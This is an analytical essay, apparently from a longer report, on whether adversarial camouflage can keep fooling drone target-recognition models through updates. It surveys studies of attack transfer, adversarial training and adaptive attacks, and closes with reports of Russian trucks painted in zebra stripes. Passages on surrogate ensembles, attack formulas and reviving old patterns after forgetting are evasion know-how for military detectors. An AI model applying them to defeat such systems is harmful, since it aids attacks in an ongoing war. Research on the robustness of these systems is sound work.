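The best measurement of the effect of retraining from scratch comes from Gmail, which scans attachments for malicious software. The best scanner depends on the file's type, which a small neural network called Magika predicts from 1,536 bytes taken from the beginning, middle and end of the file. If Magika mistakes a malicious PDF for another type, Gmail may send it to the wrong scanner. Google had published the weights that Gmail was using, so any attacker had white-box access to the model.

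In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind (2025) tested attacks on Magika using 1,130 files, ten of each type it recognised. Using the published weights, they fooled Magika about 90 percent of the time by changing a handful of bytes. With Gmail's permission, they also sent a malicious PDF through Gmail to their own second account after removing its file extension.

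The team then considered what would happen if Google retrained Magika and kept the new weights secret. The attacker would have to train a surrogate model on similar files, from a different random start, and hope that attacks on the surrogate also worked on Magika. With 10 bytes changed, the success rate fell from 90 to 35 percent.

Those two rates limit *s*. If 90 of 100 attacks fool the old version and 35 fool the new one, then between 25 and 35 fool both, so *s* is between 0.28 and 0.39. The paper also reports that changing five bytes is enough for 90 percent of files and changing ten is enough for nearly all of them, which would put *s* at about 0.35.

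A blind update thus removed most of the attack's power with a single training run. But the attacker could recover much of it by training several surrogates from different random starts and searching for changes that fooled all of them at once. One extra surrogate helped considerably, and with many, the success rate approached that of an attack using the real weights. A change that fools ten models has to exploit something they share, which the next version probably shares too.

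The hiding side would mostly need more computing time to train extra surrogates, and computing took only 2 of the 42 days in the previous section's estimate for film. Training ten surrogates on ten graphics cards would take about as long as training one, so the refresh time would hardly change.

### A different design or a secret key

Changing the classifier's architecture protected it better than retraining it from a new random start. Nasr and colleagues found that attacks transferred notably less well when the target's layers differed from the surrogate's. An attacker could improve the odds by training surrogates with a variety of depths and layer widths, but couldn't be sure of success against a defender with a lot of computing power. Drone makers have less freedom to change architecture, since they need small models and often start from public ones.

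The team also tried changing which bytes the classifier looked at. This sharply reduced transfer, but the attacker brought success back above 90 percent by training up to 4,096 surrogates on randomly chosen byte positions. The attacker needed fewer surrogates when it could send test files to the classifier and see the results. The equivalent on a drone would be a secret way of cropping or resizing the image before the model processes it. To run such tests, the side hiding from the drone would need a captured one that still switches on.

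Before the classifier processes a file, the defence that Google finally deployed scrambles each block of 16 bytes with one round of AES, a standard cipher, using a secret key. An attacker without the key can't predict how changing one byte will alter the classifier's input. Even an attacker with 512 surrogate models trained on different keys had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20 percent of the time. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file.

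This gives a recognition model something like a military radio's encryption key, except that changing the key requires retraining the model. The method probably wouldn't work on a drone. More rounds of scrambling made the file classifier much less accurate, and the team doesn't know whether the method would suit harder tasks. Recognising a truck depends on edges between neighbouring pixels, which scrambling would damage. Anyone who captured a drone without encryption could also recover the key.

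### Replacing a leaked model

Ding and colleagues studied a problem closer to the one that captured drones create. In their setting, the owner replaces the model each time it leaks, and the attacker uses all the leaked versions to attack the next one. The owner has no new training data.

Retraining from a new random start doesn't solve this problem, according to the team, because models trained on the same data tend to learn similar things. An earlier method added randomly chosen artificial images to each version's training data, but as more versions leaked, attacks on the next version still succeeded about 90 percent of the time.

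This result differs from the 35 percent in the Gmail study, where the attackers had one surrogate model and changed 10 bytes out of 1,536. Attackers in this study could change every pixel slightly and combine several leaked models. With many surrogates, the Gmail attack also came close to full strength.

The team's own method uses artificial images chosen to cluster around one unusual combination of features. There are about a fifth as many of them as there are real images in the category the owner wants to protect. Training on them shifts the model's decision boundary in a direction specific to that version. The owner trains 50 candidates, attacks each using all the information available from the leaked versions, and deploys the one that resists best. The table gives the results for eight successive versions.

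| Task | Accuracy, ordinary model | Accuracy, new method | Attacks built on one other version that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 92.1% | 91.4% | 19% |
| Skin lesions | 88.7% | 90.5% | 13% |
| Faces | 98.9% | 98.6% | 2% |

Because the team sent only attacks that had worked on the earlier version, the last column directly measures *s*. The 2 percent figure applies to an attacker who has only one other version, but an attacker who combined all seven earlier versions of the object model fooled the eighth 75.2 percent of the time. An input filter that recognised attacks built on earlier versions lowered this to 22.5 percent.

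A simplified example in the same paper shows why the protection wears off. Each model is a straight line through a flat map of possible inputs, and attacks are the inputs in the wedge that the line puts on the wrong side. Here *s* is the area that two versions' wedges share, divided by the area of the first. If the second line tilts the opposite way, the wedges don't overlap and *s* is zero. But each leaked version gives the attacker another wedge to use, so later versions have less room to be different.

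Drone makers could train replacement models in advance, as the team suggests, and switch factories to a new version on the day they learn of a capture. An input filter might work even better on a drone than on a website, because detecting an old adversarial pattern on an object reveals that somebody is hiding there.

The method would need changes. The attacks in this study make the model put an image in a particular wrong category, and the artificial images protect that category. A truck's crew wants the model to report nothing, so there may be no category to protect.

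### Attacks from 2015 against models from 2020

Over several years, a whole field replaces its architectures and training methods. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, took four image classifiers that were leading models in 2015 and computed small changes to photographs that fooled all four. The changes moved no pixel by more than about 6 percent of the brightness range. The four models' top-5 accuracy, the share of photographs for which the right label is among the five best guesses, fell from 93 percent to zero. The team then showed the same altered photographs to newer models, including these:

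| Model | Published | Top-5 accuracy, normal photographs | Top-5, altered | Top-1 (first guess only), altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | Dec 2015 | 93% | 36% | 8% |
| ResNeXt-101 | Nov 2016 | 95% | 44% | 15% |
| Dual Path Network | July 2017 | 95% | 58% | 25% |
| WSL-ResNeXt-101 | May 2018 | 98% | 79% | 49% |
| SSL-ResNeXt-101 | May 2019 | 97% | 61% | 26% |
| ViT-16 | Oct 2020 | 97% | 86% | 57% |

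Since every altered photograph fooled the 2015 models, *s* is the share that the newer model gets wrong. By the top-5 measure, *s* fell from 0.64 to 0.14 in five years. The team concludes that the attack became nearly ineffective, but ViT-16's first guess was still wrong for 43 percent of the altered photographs, compared with 17 percent of normal ones. A drone's software acts on its best guess, so top-1 is probably the more relevant measure.

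If *s* declined at a constant rate between ResNet-101 and ViT-16, it halved about every 26 months by the top-5 measure and every 53 months by the top-1 measure. Even the faster decline is slow by the standards of this war, and waiting for newer models won't help an army whose trucks get new paint every few weeks.

Training also matters more than publication date. Two versions of ResNeXt-101 that appeared in May 2019, with the same architecture but different training, had top-5 accuracies of 61 and 76 percent on the altered photographs. A drone maker with access to much more varied data might therefore gain several years' worth of robustness in one update.

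The study's main argument concerns people who try to hide from facial recognition. Fawkes, a free program with more than 500,000 downloads, adds faint changes to photographs before their owners post them online. A recognition model that trains on these photographs learns the wrong features and later fails to recognise the person. The first release, in July 2020, worked only against the model its makers targeted. An update in April 2021 caused errors every time on its new target and also worked on several older models, but not on MagFace, published a month earlier. The update did little for people who had already posted half their pictures with the old release. The model it targeted misidentified them only 6 percent of the time.

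Once a company has copied a photograph altered to fool its model, the owner can't change that copy, but the company can try a better model on it every year. The alteration has to fool every future model, because the company needs only one that succeeds. The same problem affects any attack that can't be changed after release if the target can keep the data and try again later.

The argument mostly fails for trucks, for a reason Radiya-Dixit and colleagues point out. When people change what the camera records at the moment of recognition, the side running the model has to commit first and the other side can adapt. A better model next month doesn't help against a truck that drove past today. But waiting does help against targets that stay put. If Ukraine keeps footage of a camouflaged depot, it can run each new version on the old video, and the camouflage has to fool every one. The same is true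 of a dug-in gun, or a truck whose crew can't repaint it for six weeks.

### From files and faces to trucks

These experiments show that independently trained models share weaknesses, that a blind update weakens attacks without eliminating them, and that an attacker who trains an attack against several models can recover much of the lost effectiveness. The same should apply to drones, because their models learn in the same way.

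The numbers carry over to drones much less well. Changed bytes and altered pixels in a digital photograph reach the classifier exactly as the attacker made them, while paint loses some of its margin on the way to the camera. A classifier also gives one answer for each input, whereas a pattern on a truck has to keep the detector's score for every box around the truck below the threshold for as long as the drone is looking. In the Gmail and leaked-model studies, old and new versions also learned from similar data. A drone maker's update would normally include new footage, which should make *s* lower, but these studies don't show how much lower.

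### Patterns across generations of detectors

Experiments on object detectors are closer to the drone case. Many use YOLO, a family of fast, open-source detectors whose higher-numbered versions are usually newer. A new YOLO generation changes the architecture more than a firm's routine update would. But researchers often download detectors trained on the same public images, which makes the models more alike than two versions of a military detector.

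The test most similar to a blind update, and one of the oldest, comes from *Making an Invisibility Cloak (2019)*, which describes patches that hide people from detectors. When the researchers retrained the same detectors, all the patches transferred well to the new versions. Patches built on YOLO also worked on Faster R-CNN, a slower type of detector that first proposes regions and then examines them, but patches built on Faster R-CNN did little against YOLO.

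*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), from the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, comes closest to military camouflage. Its pattern is made of angular patches in a fixed set of colours, like the splinter camouflage on some uniforms. The computer only moves the patches, guided by one detector, YOLOv10b. The researchers then put the pattern on computer-generated people and tested it against other YOLO models, from version 9 to version 12.

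The optimised pattern lowered average precision by a mean of 0.37, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with a random arrangement of the same colours. It lowered YOLOv10b's own score by a similar amount, 0.32 to 0.43 depending on the colours. The drop varied from 0.18 for YOLOv9e to 0.51 for YOLOv10s. So the pattern lost little of its effect on average against other generations, though a hunting side that happened to choose YOLOv9e would have kept much more of its precision.

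The experiment was entirely digital, and all the detectors were trained on COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs. Swapping the pattern's colours for another set removed almost all of its effect, which would be a problem for an army that wants the same design in green for summer and white for winter.

The side trying to avoid detection needs patterns built on older models to work on newer ones. *Patch of Invisibility* (2023) reports that patches built on small versions of YOLOv3 and YOLOv4 also worked well on YOLOv5s. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) covers YOLOv2 to YOLOv9 and finds that weaknesses persist from one version to the next. Some published results show transfer in the opposite direction, from newer models to older ones. In *AdvSerial* (2026), for example, a patch built on YOLOv5 had an 87 percent success rate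 against YOLOv2.

A change to a different type of detector is a bigger obstacle to an attack, although findings differ on how big. *AdvSerial* found that patches built on YOLO models succeeded against Faster R-CNN only 4 to 30 percent of the time, whereas both the 2019 study and the 2026 pedestrian study report good transfer in that direction. YOLO patches succeeded 16 to 62 percent of the time against D-DETR, a transformer-based detector, while patches built on D-DETR succeeded about 74 percent of the time against YOLO models. The hiding side may therefore do better with a surrogate of a different type from the model it expects to face.

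Bayer, Münch and colleagues (2024), in *Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection*, found that patches built on larger models transfer better to other models than patches built on smaller ones. This favours the side hiding from drones, which can compute its patches on a large model in an office, while the hunting side has to fit its model onto a drone.

Combining surrogates works for vehicles as it did for files. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes patches that were built on two detectors at once and substantially weakened others the researchers hadn't used. In *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026), camouflage for cars lowered the average precision of unseen detectors by at least 47 percent. The team also projected the camouflage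 onto 3D-printed model cars and photographed them with a phone. The detector's confidence clearly dropped, though projecting camouflage indoors is a much easier test than using it outdoors in mud and sunlight.

Attacks that aim for a precise error transfer badly to other models. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) describes camouflage that makes a self-driving car misjudge the position of another vehicle. On a detector other than the one it was built for, the camouflage shifted the vehicle's apparent position by 13 centimetres at best. A truck crew has an easier goal, because it only needs the detector to miss the truck.

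Few of these experiments test a new model version under real outdoor conditions, and the two together could weaken an attack more than either alone. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) gives an idea of the loss from printing. YOLOv3's average confidence in the objects was 0.96 without patches, 0.55 with patches pasted into the image, and 0.88 with printed patches placed in the scene. A patch that weak hardly fools the old version, so there is little reason to test it on the next one.

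Suppose a better pattern loses half its strength outdoors. In the earlier example with a cosine of 0.3, a pattern that lowers the old version's score by 8 on a computer would then lower it by 4. That would still hide the truck from the old version, so the pattern would pass the outdoor check. But it would lower the new version's score by only 1.2, and the drone would find the truck. So *s* is probably lower for painted trucks than for digital images, and the hiding side should look for patterns that pass the outdoor check by a wide margin.

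### One blind update across a fleet

Old drones also carry on flying after an update. With a supply of *N* days between the factory and the launch site, the share of launched drones that the pattern still fools, *t* days after the factory switches, is on average

$$f(t)=e^{-t/N}+s\left(1-e^{-t/N}\right)$$

if the pattern fooled every drone before the update. The first term counts drones with the old version and the second counts those with the new version that the pattern still fools. With several firms' models in use, each firm's update gives the pattern a separate chance to survive, so an average is a reasonable guide to what a truck will meet.

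With the assumed supply of 26 days and *s* = 0.39, the top of the range from the Gmail study, the pattern still fools 70 percent of launched drones after 18 days and 45 percent after two months. The share drops below half after about 45 days. If the new version resisted the pattern completely, it would drop below half after 18 days. If the firms only fine-tune and *s* stays at 0.93, the pattern still fools 94 percent of drones after two months.

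## Does training on a known attack defeat it?

Training on pictures of a known attack usually restores most of the detection lost to the attack. The retrained model also tends to work against new patterns made by the same method, but often fails on patterns made by a different one. Updating a model to handle the newest pattern can also make it worse at handling an older one. Most of the experiments use photographs of people or everyday objects, and none uses a painted truck, so their percentages are only a rough guide.

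### Getting the pattern into the training set

Engineers who have a few dozen photographs of a truck in a new disguise can label them as they would pictures of plain trucks. They can make more examples by cutting the pattern out of one photograph and pasting it onto trucks in their existing images, at random sizes, angles and brightness. Those images already have boxes and labels, so this takes almost no extra labour. But pasted patterns lack mud, folds and shadows, and the model may learn to spot the edge of the pasted area instead of the truck. The images held back for testing should therefore be real photographs.

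If the hiding side computed its pattern with a method the engineers know, they can run that method on their own model to make as many similar patterns as they like, then train on them. Researchers call this adversarial training. If a painter guessed at the pattern, the engineers have no method to rerun, but a computer can easily vary the width, angle and colour of the stripes.

Training then mixes old and new pictures. For a picture of a truck with score *s*, a common training rule changes the weights *w* by

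$$\Delta w = \eta\,(1-s)\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial w}$$

where *z* is the raw truck score and η is a small constant that sets the size of each step. The plain truck from the first section scores 0.87, so its factor (1 − *s*) is 0.13. The truck under the net scores 0.40, so its factor is 0.60. If the two pictures are otherwise alike, the netted truck pulls on the weights nearly five times as hard, and its pull fades as the model learns to recognise it.

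The model learns to rely less on features the disguise hides and more on those it leaves visible, perhaps the shadow or the shape of the cab. It may also learn to rely on the disguise itself. If every striped object in the training pictures is a truck, the model will learn to associate stripes with trucks and start to report striped awnings as trucks. Adding pictures of striped things that aren't trucks prevents some of these errors.

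Retraining a model on a known attack adjusts the same weights that it uses to score plain trucks, tanks and sheds. Unless the original images stay in the training set, nothing corrects those scores when they drift.

### Patches as a category of their own

Engineers can also train a model to detect the adversarial pattern itself. *Adversarial YOLO* (Ji, Feng and colleagues, 2021) does this for printed patches that people wear on their chests to hide from the YOLOv2 detector. It adds "patch" to the categories that YOLOv2 scores for each candidate box and leaves the rest of the design unchanged. The resulting model, Ad-YOLO, can draw overlapping boxes around the person and the patch.

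To get varied patches, the team computed some against YOLOv2, pasted them onto people in photographs, retrained the detector on those images, and computed new patches against the retrained version. Three rounds of this gave them four versions of the detector, including the original. They ran the patch computation five times against each version and saved ten patches from each run, for a total of 200. They trained Ad-YOLO on 160 and kept 40 for testing. Each run took one day on one graphics card, and training each model took four days on four cards.

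| Detector and test | Average precision for people |
|---|---|
| YOLOv2, no patches | 88.1% |
| YOLOv2, patch computed against it | 33.9% |
| Ad-YOLO, no patches | 86.9% |
| Ad-YOLO, patches from its training set on new photographs | 78.7% |
| Ad-YOLO, the 40 other patches on new photographs | 77.8% |
| Ad-YOLO, patch computed against it | 80.3% |

Ad-YOLO regained about 86 percent of the performance YOLOv2 lost to the patch. The retrained versions without a patch category scored only 56 to 62 percent when the team computed new patches against them.

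The 40 test patches did almost no more damage than the ones in the training set, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. They came from the same attack method, and probably from the same runs, so many may have been near copies of patches Ad-YOLO had already seen. In the last row, the patch computed against Ad-YOLO did slightly less damage than patches built on other versions, although an attacker who holds the weights should do at least as much damage as one who doesn't. The team used the same attack as before and probably did not find the most damaging patch.

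Some later defences find the patch, blank it out and pass the image to the original detector, which needs no retraining. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, compared 11 patch defences and found that larger patches were easier to find but did more harm even after the defence had acted. This is a problem for using the approach on vehicles, because if patterned film covers a whole truck, blanking out the pattern probably removes the truck from the image as well.

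### How many pictures does it take?

A classifier needs fairly few training images to recognise one pattern. Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, trained classifiers to tell patched photographs from clean ones, using 1,200 of each. They kept an existing network's image processing and trained only a small, simple classifier on its output. The best combination of network and classifier was right about 99 percent of the time on new photographs with the same patch. Its task was easier than a drone's, because it only had to notice the patch, not find the object underneath. Zheng and colleagues' benchmark has about 600 training images for each of its 94 patches.

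*Continual Adversarial Defense* (Wang, Ling and colleagues, 2023) describes a system designed to adapt to new attacks with just a few labelled examples per category. The defenders first train a model on one attack. When a new attack appears, they freeze all the layers that process the image and add a new set of outputs to the last layer, one for each category. With ten categories, category 3 under the second new attack becomes output 23. The software divides that number by ten and reports the remainder, which is still category 3. In a drone, "truck in stripes" would be a separate output that the software reports as a truck.

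A model trained on so few examples can memorise them, so Wang and colleagues reserve room for future attacks during the first training. To keep the model from forgetting old attacks, they store one typical set of internal numbers for each category and attack instead of the images. A small extra network sets how much weight to give the original model and the defended one.

This makes the 3,000 new frames assumed in the earlier timeline look reasonable, or even generous. But variety matters too, and 3,000 frames from one reconnaissance flight might show only six trucks on one sunny afternoon.

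### Patterns that were not in the training set

Success against the captured pattern is a poor guide to success against the next one. Kumar and Agarwal trained each classifier on one patch and tested it on nine others. Average accuracy fell to between 55 and 86 percent, depending on the classifier and the training patch. The combination that scored 99 percent on familiar patches had one of the largest drops. The one that did best on unfamiliar patches averaged 77 to 80 percent on them, but scored a few points lower than the first on familiar patches. Kumar and Agarwal warn that near-perfect scores on known patches can give "a false sense of security", and an army that chose its defence by testing it on the captured pattern could easily choose the wrong one.

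Distorting the training images in standard ways, by changing colours or cutting pieces out, hardly changed accuracy on unfamiliar patches, which was 85 percent without the distortions and between 83 and 86 percent with them. A model apparently needs training on different patterns, not just distorted copies of one.

In the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, the original Ad-YOLO scored 63 to 73 percent against five types of patch, but 18 percent against AdvCloak and 8 percent against AdvTshirt. So the gap between familiar and unfamiliar patches in the 2021 test was probably small because those patches were similar.

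### False alarms and lost accuracy

A detector that is right 99 percent of the time can still give mostly false alarms if the pattern is rare. The share of its alarms that are real is

$$\frac{p\,h}{p\,h+(1-p)\,f}$$

where *p* is the share of objects that carry the pattern, *h* is the share of those that the detector flags, and *f* is the share of harmless objects that it flags by mistake. Suppose *h* is 0.99 and *f* is 0.01. If one object in 100 carries the pattern, half the alarms are false. If one in 1,000 does, about ten out of eleven are false.

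If the software treats the pattern as a reason to look more closely, a false alarm does little harm. If it treats the pattern as a target, a drone may hit a civilian van whose paint happens to resemble the pattern. The hiding side could also paint the pattern on old sheds so that the attacker wastes drones on them.

Some defences mistake people for patches. Zheng and colleagues photographed 30 printed patches at distances of up to 9 m and under different lighting. On these photographs, PAD, one of the best defences in digital tests, did worse than many others because it tended to make this mistake, and the detector then made wrong predictions about the people.

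Ad-YOLO lost little accuracy on ordinary images, about 1.2 points of average precision for people and 0.7 points across all 20 categories in a standard test. The loss can be much larger when engineers train only on the newest attack.

### Forgetting the previous attack

In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) updated a classifier of small photographs each time a new kind of attack appeared. The first attack changed pixels slightly, with a limit on the total change. The second warped the image, the third changed pixels with a limit on the change to each one, and the fourth shifted colours. Each update started from the existing weights and used only the newest attack. The table gives the share of images that each version classified correctly.

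| Version, and the attack it was trained on last | Ordinary images | Attack 1 (pixels, total limit) | Attack 2 (warping) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, pixels with a total limit | 91% | 70% | 2% |
| 2, warping | 81% | 45% | 55% |
| 3, pixels with a limit on each | 88% | 71% | 11% |
| 4, colours | 90% | 66% | 4% |

Training on warped images protected the model against warping, but its performance fell by 10 points on ordinary images and 24 points on the first attack. Two updates later, the protection against warping had almost disappeared. Protection against the first attack returned with version 3, probably because the third attack, like the first, changes pixels slightly.

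The hiding side could exploit this by bringing back an old pattern, which for a truck crew would mean keeping its old stencils. *MADAR* (2025), a study of malware detectors, describes the same tactic. If a detector is trained only on the latest samples, attackers can reintroduce old malware that it no longer recognizes.

The obvious remedy is to keep training on the old attacks too. When Dai and colleagues did this, accuracy on warped images fell only from 54 to 45 percent over the next two updates. They also penalized the model when an attack moved its raw scores far from their values on the unaltered image. With both measures, accuracy fell from 65 to 59 percent. The penalty raised the initial training time from about 9 to 17 hours, and most of the later updates took longer too.

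Retraining from scratch on all four attacks took 13 to 61 hours, depending on the method, while updating the model on the newest attack took about 2 to 3. But training took only one of the 35 days in the earlier response timeline, so a drone maker would save little time by skipping the old pictures. On two other sets of images, Dai and colleagues found that retraining from scratch gave better results than fine-tuning. *Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training* (2025) still lists forgetting, along with large differences between attacks, as an obstacle to keeping up with new ones.

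### Better on average, worse for some images

An update that improves a model's average resistance can still expose images that were safe before. Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, tested seven published classifiers trained to resist attacks. For each model, they searched for small changes to each of 2,000 test images that would fool it. When a more resistant model replaced a less resistant one, roughly 2 to 6 percent of images had withstood the search with the old model but not with the new one.

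The average hides this because gains offset losses:

$$E_{\text{new}} = E_{\text{old}} + N - P$$

Here *E* is the share of images on which an attack succeeds, *N* is the share newly exposed when a model is replaced, and *P* is the share newly protected. In one replacement, *E* fell from 41.55 to 40.65 percent and *N* was 6.30 percent, so *P* must have been 7.20 percent. Out of 2,000 images, 144 were newly protected and 126 were newly exposed. An engineer who looked only at *E* would have seen a small improvement and missed the newly exposed images.

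Angioni and colleagues computed new changes against each model, so their figures show that some pictures become possible to attack after an update, but not how often an old pattern starts working again. For example, a truck that no paint of a given strength could hide from the April version might be possible to hide from the May version.

Tuning for accuracy on ordinary images made this much worse. One existing method trains a new model to avoid mistakes on ordinary images that the old model classified correctly. In the worst case, it cut errors on ordinary images from 12.9 to 5.4 percent but raised the share of images open to attack from 41 to 84 percent, newly exposing about 40 percent of all images. A firm that tested this update only on ordinary footage would see the improvement and miss the new exposure.

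The team's own method fine-tunes the new model on attacked images to give the right answer, stay close to its starting version, and stay close to the old model on images where the old one resisted attack. Averaged over ten replacements, this reduced the newly exposed share by only 0.18 points compared with simply swapping the models. Errors on ordinary images fell by 1.6 points, while the share of images open to attack rose by 0.3 points. The method avoids the damage that the accuracy tuning did but barely reduces the original problem. Angioni and colleagues say that it mitigates the problem without preventing it.

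The same thing happens in malware detection, where frequent retraining is routine. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) reports that up to 3–6 percent of the malicious programs a detector caught before an update could escape it afterwards. The paper's method halves that share. Drone makers could catch many such cases by keeping pictures of every past disguise and testing each new version of their model on them before release. This would add little time, but it would only cover disguises that somebody has photographed.

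### Attacks designed against the defence

Once the hunting side has a defence, the hiding side can include it in the calculation. Against a detector with a patch category, the designer would look for the pattern δ that solves

$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{t}\left[\,s_{\text{truck}}\big(t(x+\delta)\big)+\lambda\,s_{\text{patch}}\big(t(x+\delta)\big)\right]$$

where λ sets how much it matters to keep the patch score low as well. The designer needs the defended model to do this, either from a captured drone or from a surrogate trained in a similar way. Researchers call the result an adaptive attack.

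Zheng and colleagues computed adaptive attacks with full knowledge of each defence and got past most of them. SAC, which outlines the patch and removes it, failed easily. Another defence detects sharp changes between neighbouring pixels, and an attacker could get round it by making the patch smooth.

Two kinds of defence held up better. One kind looks for something a patch needs in order to work, such as unusually strong responses inside the detector, so avoiding it weakens the patch. The other is too complex or too random for an attacker to optimise a patch against easily. PAD, the most resistant of the patch-finding defences, took about 32 seconds per image. A drone flying at 25 metres per second would cover 800 metres in that time, more than the distance over which The Fourth Law's software steers.

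Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the original model's design and training data but not the defence. That may be reasonable for software running on a company's own servers, but a drone carries the defence on board, so an enemy who captures one could study it.

An adaptive attack still takes time to field, though the film takes about as long to print and fit with a second term in the formula as without it. The hiding side's extra work is mostly getting the defended model and testing, and the pattern may be somewhat weaker because it has to satisfy two conditions at once.

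### Can broad training remove the whole family?

The optimistic reply is that patterns made by similar methods look alike, so a model trained on enough of them should recognise new ones. The best evidence for this comes from Zheng and colleagues, who retrained three defences on a varied collection of patches. The full collection contains 94 patches, built with 13 attack methods against 11 detectors, and 56,400 of its images are for training. They left the AdvCloak and AdvTshirt patches out of training. The table shows average precision for detecting people before and after retraining. NAPGuard, the third defence listed, uses a separate model to find patches.

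| Patch type | SAC | Ad-YOLO | NAPGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPatch, in training | 57% → 73% | 66% → 72% | 78% → 85% |
| DM-NAP, in training | 69% → 76% | 69% → 77% | 71% → 86% |
| AdvCloak, left out | 4% → 71% | 18% → 22% | 52% → 73% |
| AdvTshirt, left out | 34% → 64% | 8% → 38% | 50% → 71% |

Broad training clearly protected SAC and NAPGuard against patches they had not been trained on. Ad-YOLO gained about as much as SAC on AdvTshirt but only 4 points on AdvCloak, and it still scored below 40 percent on both. Broad training helps, but how much depends on the defence and the patch, and two unfamiliar patch types are too few to predict how well it would work against a third.

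Other results support this. Wang and colleagues report that their system's performance levels off as it is exposed to more attacks, and suggest that it could become a lasting defence once it has seen enough variety. The scoring penalty used by Dai and colleagues raised the first version's accuracy on warped images from 2 to 48 percent before the model had seen any such images, and this improvement did not require varied attacks.

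These results don't show that retraining defeats the whole family of attacks. The patches in the table were designed against the underlying detectors, without accounting for the retrained defences. A designer with a captured drone would account for them, which is how the adaptive attacks above got past most defences.

The family may also be narrower than it sounds. Zheng and colleagues found that ordinary computed patches, which tend to look like bright noise, resembled one another, while patches designed to look natural were less similar to them. Before retraining, most defences did little against the natural-looking patches. Nets, cages and hand-painted stripes probably differ even more from ordinary computed patches, since nobody computed them against a model, so training on thousands of computed patches might not help much with a truck under branches.

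Natural-looking patches are weaker, however. With no defence, detectors scored 71 to 73 percent against the two natural-looking types that Zheng and colleagues tested, compared with 34 to 44 percent against the three ordinary types. If broad training forces the hiding side to switch from its strongest patterns to ones like these, the hunting side gains something even when no defence recognises the new patterns.

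## What happened when Russia painted trucks to confuse drones?

In late May 2026, photographs of Russian army trucks painted in black and white zebra stripes began to circulate online. The people who posted them thought the paint was meant to confuse Ukrainian drones that carry recognition models. Pictures of a truck in a swirling pattern followed within days. Most of the experts journalists asked thought the paint might help until Ukraine retrained its models. As of mid-November, nobody seems to have published a measurement showing that it ever worked, or that it stopped working.

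### Hornets on the supply roads

Russian channels blamed the new paint on the Hornet, an American-made polystyrene attack drone that Ukraine has flown since spring 2026. RFE/RL, a broadcaster funded by the US government, gives a reported price of $6,000 and describes a "choose-and-forget" attack in which software flags objects that look like targets, an operator picks one, and the drone flies into it. One person could look after several drones this way.

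Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години*, a Bulgarian summary of an article in The Telegraph, gives a lower price for the Hornet, about $4,600, and a strike zone 30 to 180 km behind the front. Strikes at this range quadrupled between February and May. Tochnyi, a group that monitors the war through public sources, located 130 strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May. The Hornet connects through Starlink, which helps it resist jamming. According to Aktuálně.cz's *Proč ruské Kamazy vypadají jako zebry?*, Ukrainian operators trained its targeting software on thousands of hours of footage of Russian equipment.

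Russia may have had a Hornet to study. *Грузовики ВС России защитили «зеброй» от дронов* (2026), from the Russian defence news site VPK.name, mentions a picture from May of one stuck on the roof of a Russian van. Nobody has reported that its computer survived or that engineers extracted the model's weights.

### What the photographs establish

The earliest dated post is from 29 May, when the X account Drone Wars shared a picture of a striped KamAZ truck. The Spanish news site Libertad Digital (2026) reproduces the post, which credits Ukrainian channels and says the paint is reportedly meant to make targeting harder for Hornets. Two days later, a Russian military Telegram channel shared a picture of a striped KamAZ with a caption about confusing the guidance systems of enemy drones.

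On 1 June Thomas Newdick described two patterns in The War Zone's *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*. One heavy truck, a KamAZ, had fairly straight stripes, and another, a Ural, had swirls that looked like leaves. The paint covered nearly everything, including the wheels and tyres, but Newdick couldn't tell whether the white was over black or the usual dark green. 24 Kanal's *Для чого росіяни фарбують військові вантажівки в камуфляж "зебра"* (2026) identifies the trucks as a KamAZ-5350 and a Ural-4320, both standard supply vehicles.

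At least one truck of each type had been painted by 1 June. The pictures don't show how many others were painted, which unit painted them, or whether they ever drove on a road that Hornets were watching. VPK.name called the paint an experiment, which is consistent with the pictures. Aktuálně.cz wrote in July that stripes were increasingly replacing ordinary camouflage, but gave no count.

RFE/RL suggested on 4 June that the swirls might mean the pattern was already changing in response to Ukraine. This is unlikely, because both patterns were public within three days of the first post, and the fastest response timeline worked out earlier takes 13 days. It seems more plausible that two workshops tried different designs at about the same time.

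### Why unfamiliar paint could work

Geert De Cubber, who studies autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that a model learns on its own which colours, patterns, textures and gradients go with each label. For Russian vehicles, forest green and the letter Z are obvious candidates, and the stripes remove at least the green. He said the paint would certainly affect the detector if Ukraine's training images contain no such patterns, but outsiders don't know what those images contain.

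De Cubber also said that a military model may be easier to fool than a civilian one because developers deliberately limit how broadly it generalizes. A model trained to find military buses, for example, shouldn't also find school buses. The same caution applies to Hornets, which attack trucks on roads that civilians also use.

Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, also told RFE/RL that the paint makes trucks look unlike the data the models were trained on, though a person would recognize them at once. *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), a summary from his Radionavigation Laboratory, has a more confident title than his remarks support, because he was reasoning from how such models work and hadn't tested the paint on one.

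Infobae's *Cómo esconderse de los drones asesinos* (2026), a Spanish translation of an article in The Economist, supports the idea with older experiments. In 2017, researchers at MIT made a plastic turtle that a computer mistook for a rifle, and another team put stickers on a road that made a Tesla's software steer into the oncoming lane. But the turtle's makers computed its pattern to fool a model, so their success is weak evidence that stripes painted by eye would work.

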